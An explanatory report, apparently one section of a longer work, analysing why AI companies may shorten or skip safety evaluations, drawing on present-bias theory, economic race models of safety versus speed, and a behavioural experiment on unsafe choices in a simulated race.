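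The condition is demanding under the invented figures from the first section, where skipping the check cost the company $5 million on average, a tenth of the expected damage. Suppose the check costs $2 million in staff and computing. The earlier figure of $20 million for a week's delay could include sales lost to a rival, which the prize now represents. Skipping then costs $3 million more than checking, so checking is stable only if the prize for releasing first is $6 million or less. If the company bore all of the damage, checking would be stable for prizes up to $96 million.

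Present bias makes the condition harder to meet, because the lab pays for the check now and for an accident later. With a bias of 2, the check feels as if it costs $4 million. The difference shrinks to $1 million, so the lab skips the check if the prize is more than $2 million.

Checking is also harder to sustain when there are more rivals. If five labs check and release together, each gets a fifth of the prize. A lab that skips the check while the others do it gets the whole prize, so all five will keep checking only if skipping costs each lab at least four-fifths of the prize more than checking does.

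The condition also depends on how much a lab gains by finishing first alone rather than in a tie. Saraf and colleagues note that if agents who tie each receive the full prize, every path that was worth considering can be an equilibrium. Two labs that could release in the same week without taking each other's customers would be close to that case, and neither would gain anything by skipping. The illustration also leaves out any harm that one lab's AI model does to the other lab, though economic models of races with shared risk include it.

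Competition could speed up safety work if a prize went to the first lab to finish its checks. In the graphs, an agent can reach the end only by doing the whole task, but a real lab could run less thorough tests and claim to have finished. Someone would therefore have to judge the quality of the work before awarding the prize.

### Deadlines and commitments

Removing an option can help a biased agent, though it can never help one who plans consistently. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of a student who has to complete two projects in a three-week course. Her effort is 1 in a week with no project, 4 in a week with one and 9 in a week with both. The reward for completing the course is 16, and her present bias is 2.

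At the end of the first week she has done neither project. Doing one in each remaining week feels like 12 (twice 4, plus 4). Leaving both until the last week feels like 11 (twice 1, plus 9), so she waits. In the last week, the two projects feel like 18 (twice 9), which is more than the reward, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires the first project by the end of the second week, she does one project in each of the last two weeks and finishes, even though the work and the reward are the same.

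*Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) gives examples of intermediate deadlines, such as separate dates for the topic, first draft and final draft of a term paper. A lab could likewise require its testers to finish certain evaluations well before training ends. Without such a rule, testers may do most of the work just before launch, as happened with GPT-4o.

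*How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) presents a related model that is closer to the problem of a skipped check. The agent may finish a project without doing the one task that its principal (the person who sets the work) cares about. The principal removes some of the agent's choices to make sure it does that task. A reward for finishing the project would not be enough, since the agent would collect it either way. For a lab, the principal could be the board or a regulator, and the removed choice would be releasing a model without the required test.

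The rule works only if the agent can't restore an option that has been removed. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, an instructor sets a deadline for somebody else. A company that sets its own deadlines can also move them, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it lengthened the interval between its evaluations.

People who know about their own bias sometimes bind themselves in advance with what economists call commitment devices. A naive agent sees no need for one because it expects to behave well anyway. A safety framework could be a commitment device if the company made it hard to break. But a company can also bind itself to the release. For example, OpenAI's early invitations to the GPT-4o launch party made it more awkward to delay the launch than to hurry the testers.

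In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) distinguish tasks with immediate costs from tasks with immediate rewards. People who don't know they are present-biased put off the first kind and do the second kind too soon. Knowing about the bias reduces the delay, but it makes people do tasks with immediate rewards even sooner, perhaps because they expect to give in later anyway. Safety work has an immediate cost and a release has an immediate reward, so if the theory applied to a lab, managers who understood their own impatience might start the tests earlier and still release too soon.

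### Splitting the work

A gentler remedy is to divide the work. Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, worked out how to split a task into parts when the agent remains free to change its mind between them. For a task on the cheapest path, the best split into two parts puts a fraction

(*b* − 1) / (2*b* − 1)

of the work in the first part. With a bias of 2, that is a third. The agent then treats the whole task as if its bias were only 1.33.

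In the fan, splitting the task into one-third and two-thirds is enough to end the delay without any prize. Starting the first third feels like 1.33 (twice one-third, plus two-thirds), while waiting feels like 1.5. Once the agent has done the first third, the remaining two-thirds also feels like 1.33, so it continues. An even split would work less well, because starting would feel like 1.5, no better than waiting. The easy part should therefore come first, as many teachers already believe. Splitting the task into enough parts almost eliminates the bias.

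OpenAI happens to follow this advice by running automated tests before slower expert work, but it does so to save effort, and the expert work may never be required. Halpern and Saraf also assume that a designer can divide a task anywhere and that stopping and restarting takes no extra effort. Some safety work is harder to divide. A test of the final safeguards on the final model can't start until both exist, and completing half of a trial with human participants may not provide half of the answer.

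### Delay without any bias

An agent can also put off work without present bias if somebody else might do it. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025), in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study what they call labour games, in which a group has to complete a number of units of work before a deadline. Each unit lowers the payoff of the agent who does it, and every agent receives a penalty if the group fails. The agents can't communicate, and none knows whether the others will help.

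Suppose a job needs five units of work and the deadline is 20 weeks away. An agent that would rather do all five units alone than see the group fail will still do nothing for 15 weeks, because somebody else might do a unit in any of those weeks. It then works for the last five weeks. If another agent does a unit in the meantime, the first agent starts even later. Schiavone and colleagues proved that when the group succeeds, it always finishes at the last possible moment, and without a firm deadline it never finishes.

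Agents that would rather fail than do the whole job alone contribute nothing, even when two of them could finish it together with an amount of effort both would accept. Schiavone and colleagues tested these predictions on four simulated agents that learned by trial and error. The two agents able to do the whole job alone each did about half of it, and the other two did very little. When each agent's first unit of work took 90% less effort, the weaker agents contributed more. An easy first step therefore helps here, as it does in Halpern and Saraf's model, but in this case because it lets an agent signal that it will take part.

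Some safety work is shared in this way. Every lab would benefit from a good test for a new danger, and each may hope another lab or a government institute will build it. The same can happen inside one company when several teams share responsibility, as Frimpong described. In *Procrastination in Teams*, Gans and Landry (2016) connect the two explanations: when biased people work in a team, procrastination can be a form of free-riding.

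Labour games describe a lab's tests of its own new model less well, because a rival can't run the tests without access to it. Outside testers can do some of the testing, but a lab that waits for them still decides when they get access.

### Whether a company can have present bias

Saraf and colleagues argue that companies are present biased because shareholders often prefer immediate profits to better long-term results. They give this as a reason to apply the model but do not test the claim. Akerlof also applied his account to bureaucratic organisations. None of these works measures present bias in an AI lab.

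The theory has critics even when it is applied to individuals. Akerlof's explanation was that events close to a person seem more important than they are. In *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, Anderson and Block (1995) dispute that this effect matters and contrast it with the standard assumption that people act rationally but make mistakes when information takes money or effort to get.

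The theory is also hard to apply to a company, because the people who lose out from a delay may not be the people who run the tests. A company can employ testers whose job is to start early, and directors who care about the long run. But it can also act more impatiently than any of its staff would, if the executive who decides on the release expects to be judged on the next quarter.

A company's impatience may also vary as different people take charge of a decision. Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, model an agent whose bias changes at random from day to day. In their examples, the agent has no bias with probability 1/3 and a bias of 3 with probability 2/3. When the cost of the task doubles each day, the expected cost still grows exponentially with the time available. If each delay multiplies the cost by only 1.5, as in the table, the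 same agent's expected cost would be 3 instead of 11.4. Giving a patient person the final say on occasional days can therefore prevent much of the damage if the cost of waiting does not rise too fast.

Present bias is also easy to confuse with ordinary self-interest. A company that bears only a tenth of the damage from an accident may skip a check because it expects to gain more by skipping it, and it would have made the same choice a year earlier. A company with present bias would plan to do the check and then put it off when the time came, although nothing else had changed. An investigator could look for that reversal by comparing early test schedules with what the company later did. Intermediate deadlines would help a company with present bias, but a self-interested company would need different incentives, such as liability for more of the damage.

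A rival's launch date is new information, so a company that shortens its tests in response may still be planning consistently. If the Raines' allegations about GPT-4o are right, the compressed testing would be evidence of competition rather than present bias. A delay that wasn't prompted by new information would fit present bias better. Anthropic's finishing a round of evaluations three days late in 2024 might be an example, but outsiders couldn't tell that apart from evaluations that simply took longer than expected.

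## Economic models of firms that compete to release first

In the model of Saraf and colleagues, an agent can't win the prize without doing all the work. Economists have also modelled races in which a firm can give up some safety to finish sooner. Some of these models let a firm spend less on safety or release a product before testing it, so they apply directly to companies that leave safety checks unfinished. Others hold safety work fixed and let firms choose only how fast they develop more capable AI. Those models can explain why companies hurry, but a company that develops quickly may still finish every test.

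### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. The model assumes that the first AI will be very powerful, so each team has a reason to skimp on safety precautions if that helps it win. In the Nash equilibrium, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises when the teams know more about each other.

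An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two teams each have a skill between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the higher value of skill minus safety wins. A team earns 1 if it wins with a safe AI and nothing otherwise.

If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which leads to disaster half the time. At that level, cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning by the same proportion as it would lower the chance that a win is safe.

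If both teams can see both skills, the weaker team cuts its safety to zero because it has nothing to lose. The stronger team stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, so with a lead of 0.2 it chooses a safety level of 0.2. The average lead is a third, so disaster follows two-thirds of the time. With five teams, the average lead over the runner-up is only a sixth, and disaster follows five-sixths of the time.

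Enmity lowers safety here because these teams place no value on a rival's safe success. If each valued it half as much as its own, the weaker team would take less risk to overtake its rival, and a team leading by 0.2 could maintain a safety level of 0.4. If skills ranged from 0 to 3 and neither team knew its own or its rival's, both would choose full safety, because cutting safety would seldom change who won.

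### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

The model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closest to the decision an AI company faces before a release. Two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release it in the first of two periods, or test it during that period and decide in the second whether to release it. A firm earns 1 per period if its product is safe and it is the only seller. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe if released, and the firm is liable for part of the damage.

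Releasing the product shows for certain whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Testing catches a fault only some of the time, though it never raises a false alarm.

The first firm to release has a first-mover advantage, meaning it keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives. For example, it can use data from its users to improve its model, and customers who have built the product into their work may not want to switch.

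Suppose first that the test catches every fault, and that an untested release loses money on average. The two firms together then earn the most by waiting, since an early release would teach them nothing that the test wouldn't. But a firm that releases alone gets a larger share of the later market if both products turn out to be safe. If both periods count equally, this gain is

(chance that both products are safe) × (first mover's share − ½).

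If the gain is larger than the expected loss from an early release, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is less than half of that loss, both wait. Between those two levels there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release early. Both are possible because firms that release together split the market and therefore the expected loss, so a firm that releases early expects to lose less if its rival does too. Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium, in which both release early, a race to the bottom driven by the "fear of missing out".

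The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, liability equals one period's profit, and the correlation between the two products' risks is 0.5. An early release then loses 0.10 on average. Each firm earns 0.287 if both wait and 0.237 if both release early.

| Share the first mover keeps | Profit from releasing early alone | Profit from waiting while the rival releases | Equilibrium |
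|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.220 | 0.254 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.252 | 0.222 | Both wait, or both release |
| 90% | 0.317 | 0.156 | Both release |

Similar products make a race more likely because they are more often both safe, and the firms then compete for the same customers. If the two products' risks were independent, the chance that both were safe would fall from 33% to 20%. With a 90% share for the first mover, the gain from releasing early would then fall to 0.08, less than the expected loss of 0.10, so a firm that expected its rival to wait would also wait.

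Similarity between products can also have the opposite effect, because each firm can learn from its rival's release. Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance of being unsafe. The test catches 80% of faults, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. A firm that releases early alone earns 0.04 on average, while the rival that watches it earns 0.16. If both wait and rely on their tests, each earns 0.092. Neither firm wants to go first, even though their combined earnings would be 0.20 if one did and only 0.184 if both waited.

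Firms therefore wait for each other when their products are alike, their tests miss many faults and releasing first brings little advantage. A better test can make them race instead. If the test in the last example caught 95% of faults and the chance of an unsafe product were 53%, both firms would release early, even though they would earn most if both waited.

The outcome also depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. Choi and colleagues consider cases where liability equals one period's profit and both periods count equally. Just above a 50% chance of an unsafe product, the firms can end up in a race. At higher risk, they may wait when they would jointly earn more by releasing. Above about 73%, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

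Here, "waiting too long" means waiting longer than is best for the firms' profits. If a catastrophe would do enough damage and both periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. In that case, each firm's wish to let the other go first benefits the public because it discourages early release.

Firms that release early in this model skip the test, so the model applies to skipped checks as well as to speed. But a firm in the model can't run half of a test or pay for a better one, and Choi and colleagues leave investment in safety for future research. Their model therefore fits a company that skips an evaluation better than one that cuts it from three weeks to one. It also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which would not hold for a developer that had published its AI model's weights.

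Choi and colleagues' result on liability qualifies the inequality in the first section. There, a company that bore all of the damage would make the same choice as society, but only because the inequality leaves out the benefits customers would get from an earlier release. For a single firm with no rivals, they find that the right liability is *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the damage and *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit. If consumers gain three times as much as the firm, the firm should pay for a quarter of the damage. A firm that paid for all of it would hold back useful products for too long.

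Even well-designed liability rules do not remove the advantage of releasing first. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest public support for models whose weights anyone can download, which could make it harder for the first mover to keep its customers. They see a case for regulating risky releases directly where such measures fall short.

### More firms and believable promises

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm decides how much to spend on safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the finish. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of finishing first. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and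 is more dangerous.

When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a 38% chance of happening if the firm stays out and a 40% chance if it joins. Joining also gives the firm a 20% chance of a prize worth 60. Its expected loss is 28 if it joins and 38 if it stays out, so it joins.

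Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, extra resources can lower the risk because firms can also put some of them into safety, while above it they raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are competing.

A firm can sometimes gain by committing to slower and safer development. If rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down too, and all the firms may be better off. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that this could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation, since a rule that applies to every firm reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

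But rivals have to believe the promise, and AI companies have rewritten their own safety frameworks before. The model also treats safety as a single kind of spending, so it doesn't distinguish between the ways a company could shift money towards speed, such as dropping an evaluation, hiring fewer safety researchers or protecting its weights less well.

### Two firms that hold back without a regulator

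In the models described so far, each firm decides without first seeing how its rival responds to restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and both firms can develop faster than that. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means developing no faster than safety knowledge allows.

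Whether they do so depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes when the firms race. Let *g* be the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* from its own development at top speed and shrinks at rate *β* from its rival's. If the hazard is below

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*),

the firms can't sustain pacing. This is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing, so with a smaller hazard both would rather take the risk. If the hazard is above

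(1 − *g*) × *α*,

permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. This is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, so with a larger hazard a firm level with safety knowledge gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The hazard in these conditions is an average that allows for the risk to rise as firms get further ahead of safety knowledge.

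In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both equilibria exist. If its rival keeps racing, a leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing. It therefore races to earn 1.5% more, although both firms would earn more if both paced.

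Faster progress on safety and higher risk both favour pacing. Greater patience among firms also favours it when the risk rises as they get further ahead of safety knowledge. If safety knowledge is far behind, the leader would have to pause for so long that it prefers to keep racing. The two firms may therefore find it easier to start holding back before they get far ahead.

Two firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race if the other does, but each has to notice when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when rivals see a model only after its release. A longer delay before rivals see the model lets a firm build a bigger lead in secret, which makes cheating more attractive. At moderate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough.

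This makes openness about internal models seem helpful, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals raises risk. The results are compatible because the models give teams different options. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, a team that learns its rival's skill can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a team can also respond to a rival's cheating by racing, so the rival has something to lose by cheating.

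The model covers only the speed of development. Its firms don't test anything and can't speed up the growth of safety knowledge. Two companies could agree to pace their research and still release AI models before finishing their evaluations.

### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster rival labs develop AI than they would under a rule that bound them all. He models three labs during what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, this period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common rule.

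In one economic model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Because safety research continues during a delay, a slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. In the main scenario, this benefit outweighs the risk of spending longer at each level.

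Labs go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. First, they compete for commercial leadership, and a lab that releases earlier is more likely to win it. Second, part of the risk created by one lab's speed falls on the others, an effect called the hazard externality. With three labs, each takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

To see how the forces combine, consider a lab deciding whether to take another month. It accepts the delay only if the month lowers total hazard by at least

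*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Total hazard is the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the takeoff period. *N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn, and it is half here. The contest sensitivity *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

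With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a lab will spend a month on safety work only if that lowers total hazard by at least about 8.3%. A common rule delays all labs equally and leaves their odds of winning unchanged, so under that rule a lab accepts any month that lowers total hazard by at least 0.25%.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
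|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from putting Gan's research share into his formula for arrival dates. The other figures are his.

Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. If Gan instead removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same gain in its odds of winning.

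These percentages depend on how dangerous full-speed development is. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tried 25%. At 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. Removing it closes an average of 44% across both orders, so the hazard externality accounts for slightly more than half.

These results come from an assumed scenario, not from measurements of how labs respond to competition. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing on capability research, then chose the contest sensitivity that made them do so. Discounting and the hazard externality alone were too weak to produce such a fast race, so he attributed the rest of the speed to the contest. Anyone who doubts that companies race that hard also has reason to doubt how much of the speed comes from the contest. If the takeoff period is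 shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no contest sensitivity produces the assumed research share.

The common rule also nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. Labs still finish only because their computing power doubles every six months. Gan chose the rule to maximise the labs' combined payoff, without counting the effects on customers or anyone else. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

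In Gan's main scenario, each lab spends a larger share of its computing on capability research as the number of labs grows: 11% with two labs, 50% with three, and the maximum of 95% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms raise the risk, but their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, while each of Gan's labs has its own. Gan's result on research shares depends on assuming that the industry's total hazard at any given research share stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may spend less on research as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

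Gan is less optimistic about a promise by a single company. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. When one lab makes a small cut, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would earn without winning it. In the main scenario the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small cut has almost no effect on the other labs.

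Labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its research findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, as Gan acknowledges. Publishing could also make the labs' models more alike, and Choi and colleagues found that similar products can make a race to release more likely.

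### Audits that leave speed free

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Turning the accord into law would make the audits binding but still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

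The audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, using all the computing that remains. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

A fall of 21 percentage points is a large benefit for a measure that does not affect speed. But the calculation assumes that audits would increase safety research fivefold. Gan does not model how well audits work, so his results can't show whether audits would lead a company to finish a test it would otherwise have skipped.

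Gan's labs also make no separate decision about release. A lab arrives on the date its research determines, and no auditor can hold its model back. An audit that a model had to pass before release could delay the lab's arrival and so change its chance of winning the prize. Gan's conclusion about audits that observe and report may therefore not extend to audits that can stop a release.

A limit on the speed of research would not guarantee that labs finish their safety checks either. Two labs held to the same pace might have new models ready in the same week, and either could still release first by skipping a test. Whether skipping it was worthwhile would still depend on the half-the-prize condition from the previous section. Regulators who want both slower development and completed checks may therefore need separate rules for each.

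### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In the first section's example, each company earns more by cutting its evaluations short, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people often explain the AI race as one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects the comparison. It begins with a question many students ask about superintelligence: "Why are we still building this?" The usual answer is that AI is an arms race, and the essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed fanciful.

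The economic models give the objection some support. In the example based on Choi and colleagues, if the first mover keeps 70% of the market, a firm that expects its rival to wait does best by waiting too. Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern at moderate levels of risk, where each firm is willing to pace if the other does. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each firm would rather match its rival's restraint than take advantage of it. The difficulty is that neither can be sure what the other will do.

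The same models also include cases in which firms race. When the first mover keeps 90% of the market, the payoffs do form a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm earns more by releasing early alone than by waiting along with its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't sustain restraint when the risk is low enough. At moderate levels of risk they can, but a firm that expects its rival to keep racing will race as well. So even if the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, companies may not slow down.

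The disagreement is about how much a company gains by releasing a model before finishing its safety checks while its rivals finish theirs. If it gains more than it would if they all finished, companies won't keep promises to do so unless something changes the payoffs, such as liability or a penalty for skipping tests. If it gains less, companies might need only reliable evidence that their rivals are finishing their checks, which outside evaluators could help provide.

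The incentive to skip a single test may differ from the incentive to race for years. At Gan's contest sensitivity, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, while a one-week head start raises them by less than 2%. If the benefit of a lead grows that gradually, a lab has much less to gain by skipping a one-week evaluation than by outpacing its rivals' research for a year. A single week could be worth far more if a launch decides which product customers adopt.

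## A behavioural experiment on unsafe choices in a race

In the economic models, companies work out the best response to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people respond in a simple race. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paired them. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round.

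Participants tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, but a large increase in risk made little difference to their choices. The experiment can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize.

### The rules of the race

A Safe choice moves a company one step forward, and an Unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps. Both players choose at the same time, then see each other's choice, earnings, progress and risk. The table shows what a player earns in each round, in units worth 2 pence each.

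| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player with more steps then wins a prize of 100 units, or each player gets 50 if they tie.

The winner may suffer a setback, with a probability of

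cap × (number of Unsafe choices ÷ number of rounds),

where the cap is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A setback wipes out everything the winner earned in the race, including the prize. Players who tie face the same risk. A player who loses the race faces none and keeps the earnings from each round. The game builds on a theoretical race in *To regulate or not* (2019), where cutting corners also saves money and speeds up development.

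Here is an invented race of five rounds between companies A and B, with a cap of 60%.

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

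A wins by half a step and has 108.4 units, including the prize. It chose Unsafe in three rounds out of five, so it has a 36% chance of losing everything, and its expected earnings are 69.4. B keeps 6.6. If B had chosen Unsafe once more, in the last round, the two would have tied with 58 units each and the same 36% risk. Each would then have had expected earnings of 37.1, more than five times what B kept, but B could not have known that the race was about to end.

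Each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the player who chooses Unsafe more often wins, even if the difference is a single choice. The cap determines whether winning this way is worth the risk. The next table gives a player's expected earnings when both players make the same choice in every round.

| Cap | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
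| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With a 10% cap, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. With a cap of 60% or 90%, a player who has to stick to one choice does best by matching the rival. Both players choosing Safe is then an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Unsafe, as in the cases from the economic models where firms hold back only if they expect their rivals to.

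### Results of the preregistered tests

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, publishing them before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, and they expected a person's attitude to risk to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time with the 60% cap and 56.4% of the time with the 90% cap. A winner who chose Unsafe at those rates would have had a 33% chance of losing everything under the lower cap and a 51% chance under the higher one. The study was too small to detect a slight difference between the groups, but it would probably have detected a large one.

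Each participant first picked one of six gambles, which measured their attitude to risk. The gambles ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap after the first participants did not behave as their model had predicted. Participants with this cap chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This was significantly more than in either of the other groups in a simple comparison, which treated the two players in a pair as independent even though they influenced each other. The groups also differed in ways other than the cap. For example, 69% of participants with the 10% cap were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the groups with 60% and 90% caps. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that allowed for pairing, nationality, age, sex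 and attitude to risk.

People therefore seem to have responded only weakly to the size of the risk. With the 10% cap, they chose Safe more than a third of the time, although Unsafe would have earned them more. With the 90% cap, they chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always chose Safe would have earned far more than two who always chose Unsafe.

### Responding to the rival

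The best-known results come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han designed after seeing that their hypotheses had failed. Such results are more likely to be due to chance, because researchers can look for many patterns and report the ones they find.

These analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607 (*p* = 0.002). For a player who chose Safe in that round and is about level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe are therefore about 1.8 times as high (*e*^0.607) after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. If such a player would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe choice by the rival, the player would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. Given the standard error, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere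 from 1.3 to 2.7.

The link is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. The coefficient is 0.282, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and narrowly misses significance at the 5% level (*p* = 0.057). That regression gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, so the weaker link may mean that some of the apparent copying reflects pairs that were riskier from the start. But players who copy each other can also make their pair riskier over time, and adjusting for the baseline would then hide some real copying.

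The evidence is less consistent for the claim in the study's title, that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% (*p* = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.113). In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

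The results are mixed partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. A player who prefers Unsafe will often be in the lead and will often choose it again, which can hide any caution that comes from leading. An experimenter could separate the effect of leading from the player's preference by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points in the same data, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). But the rules make the player with more Unsafe choices the winner, so the gap is not evidence about how people behave when they are winning.

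A player's choices were hard to predict even from the rival's last choice, the player's own last choice, the gap, the cap and the round. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict choices from this information, and its balanced accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model with four strategies to explain the results. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their choice. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's last choice.

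In the model, players in a large population sometimes adopt the strategy of someone who earns more. If the other player earns *d* units more, the chance of switching is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* × *d*)),

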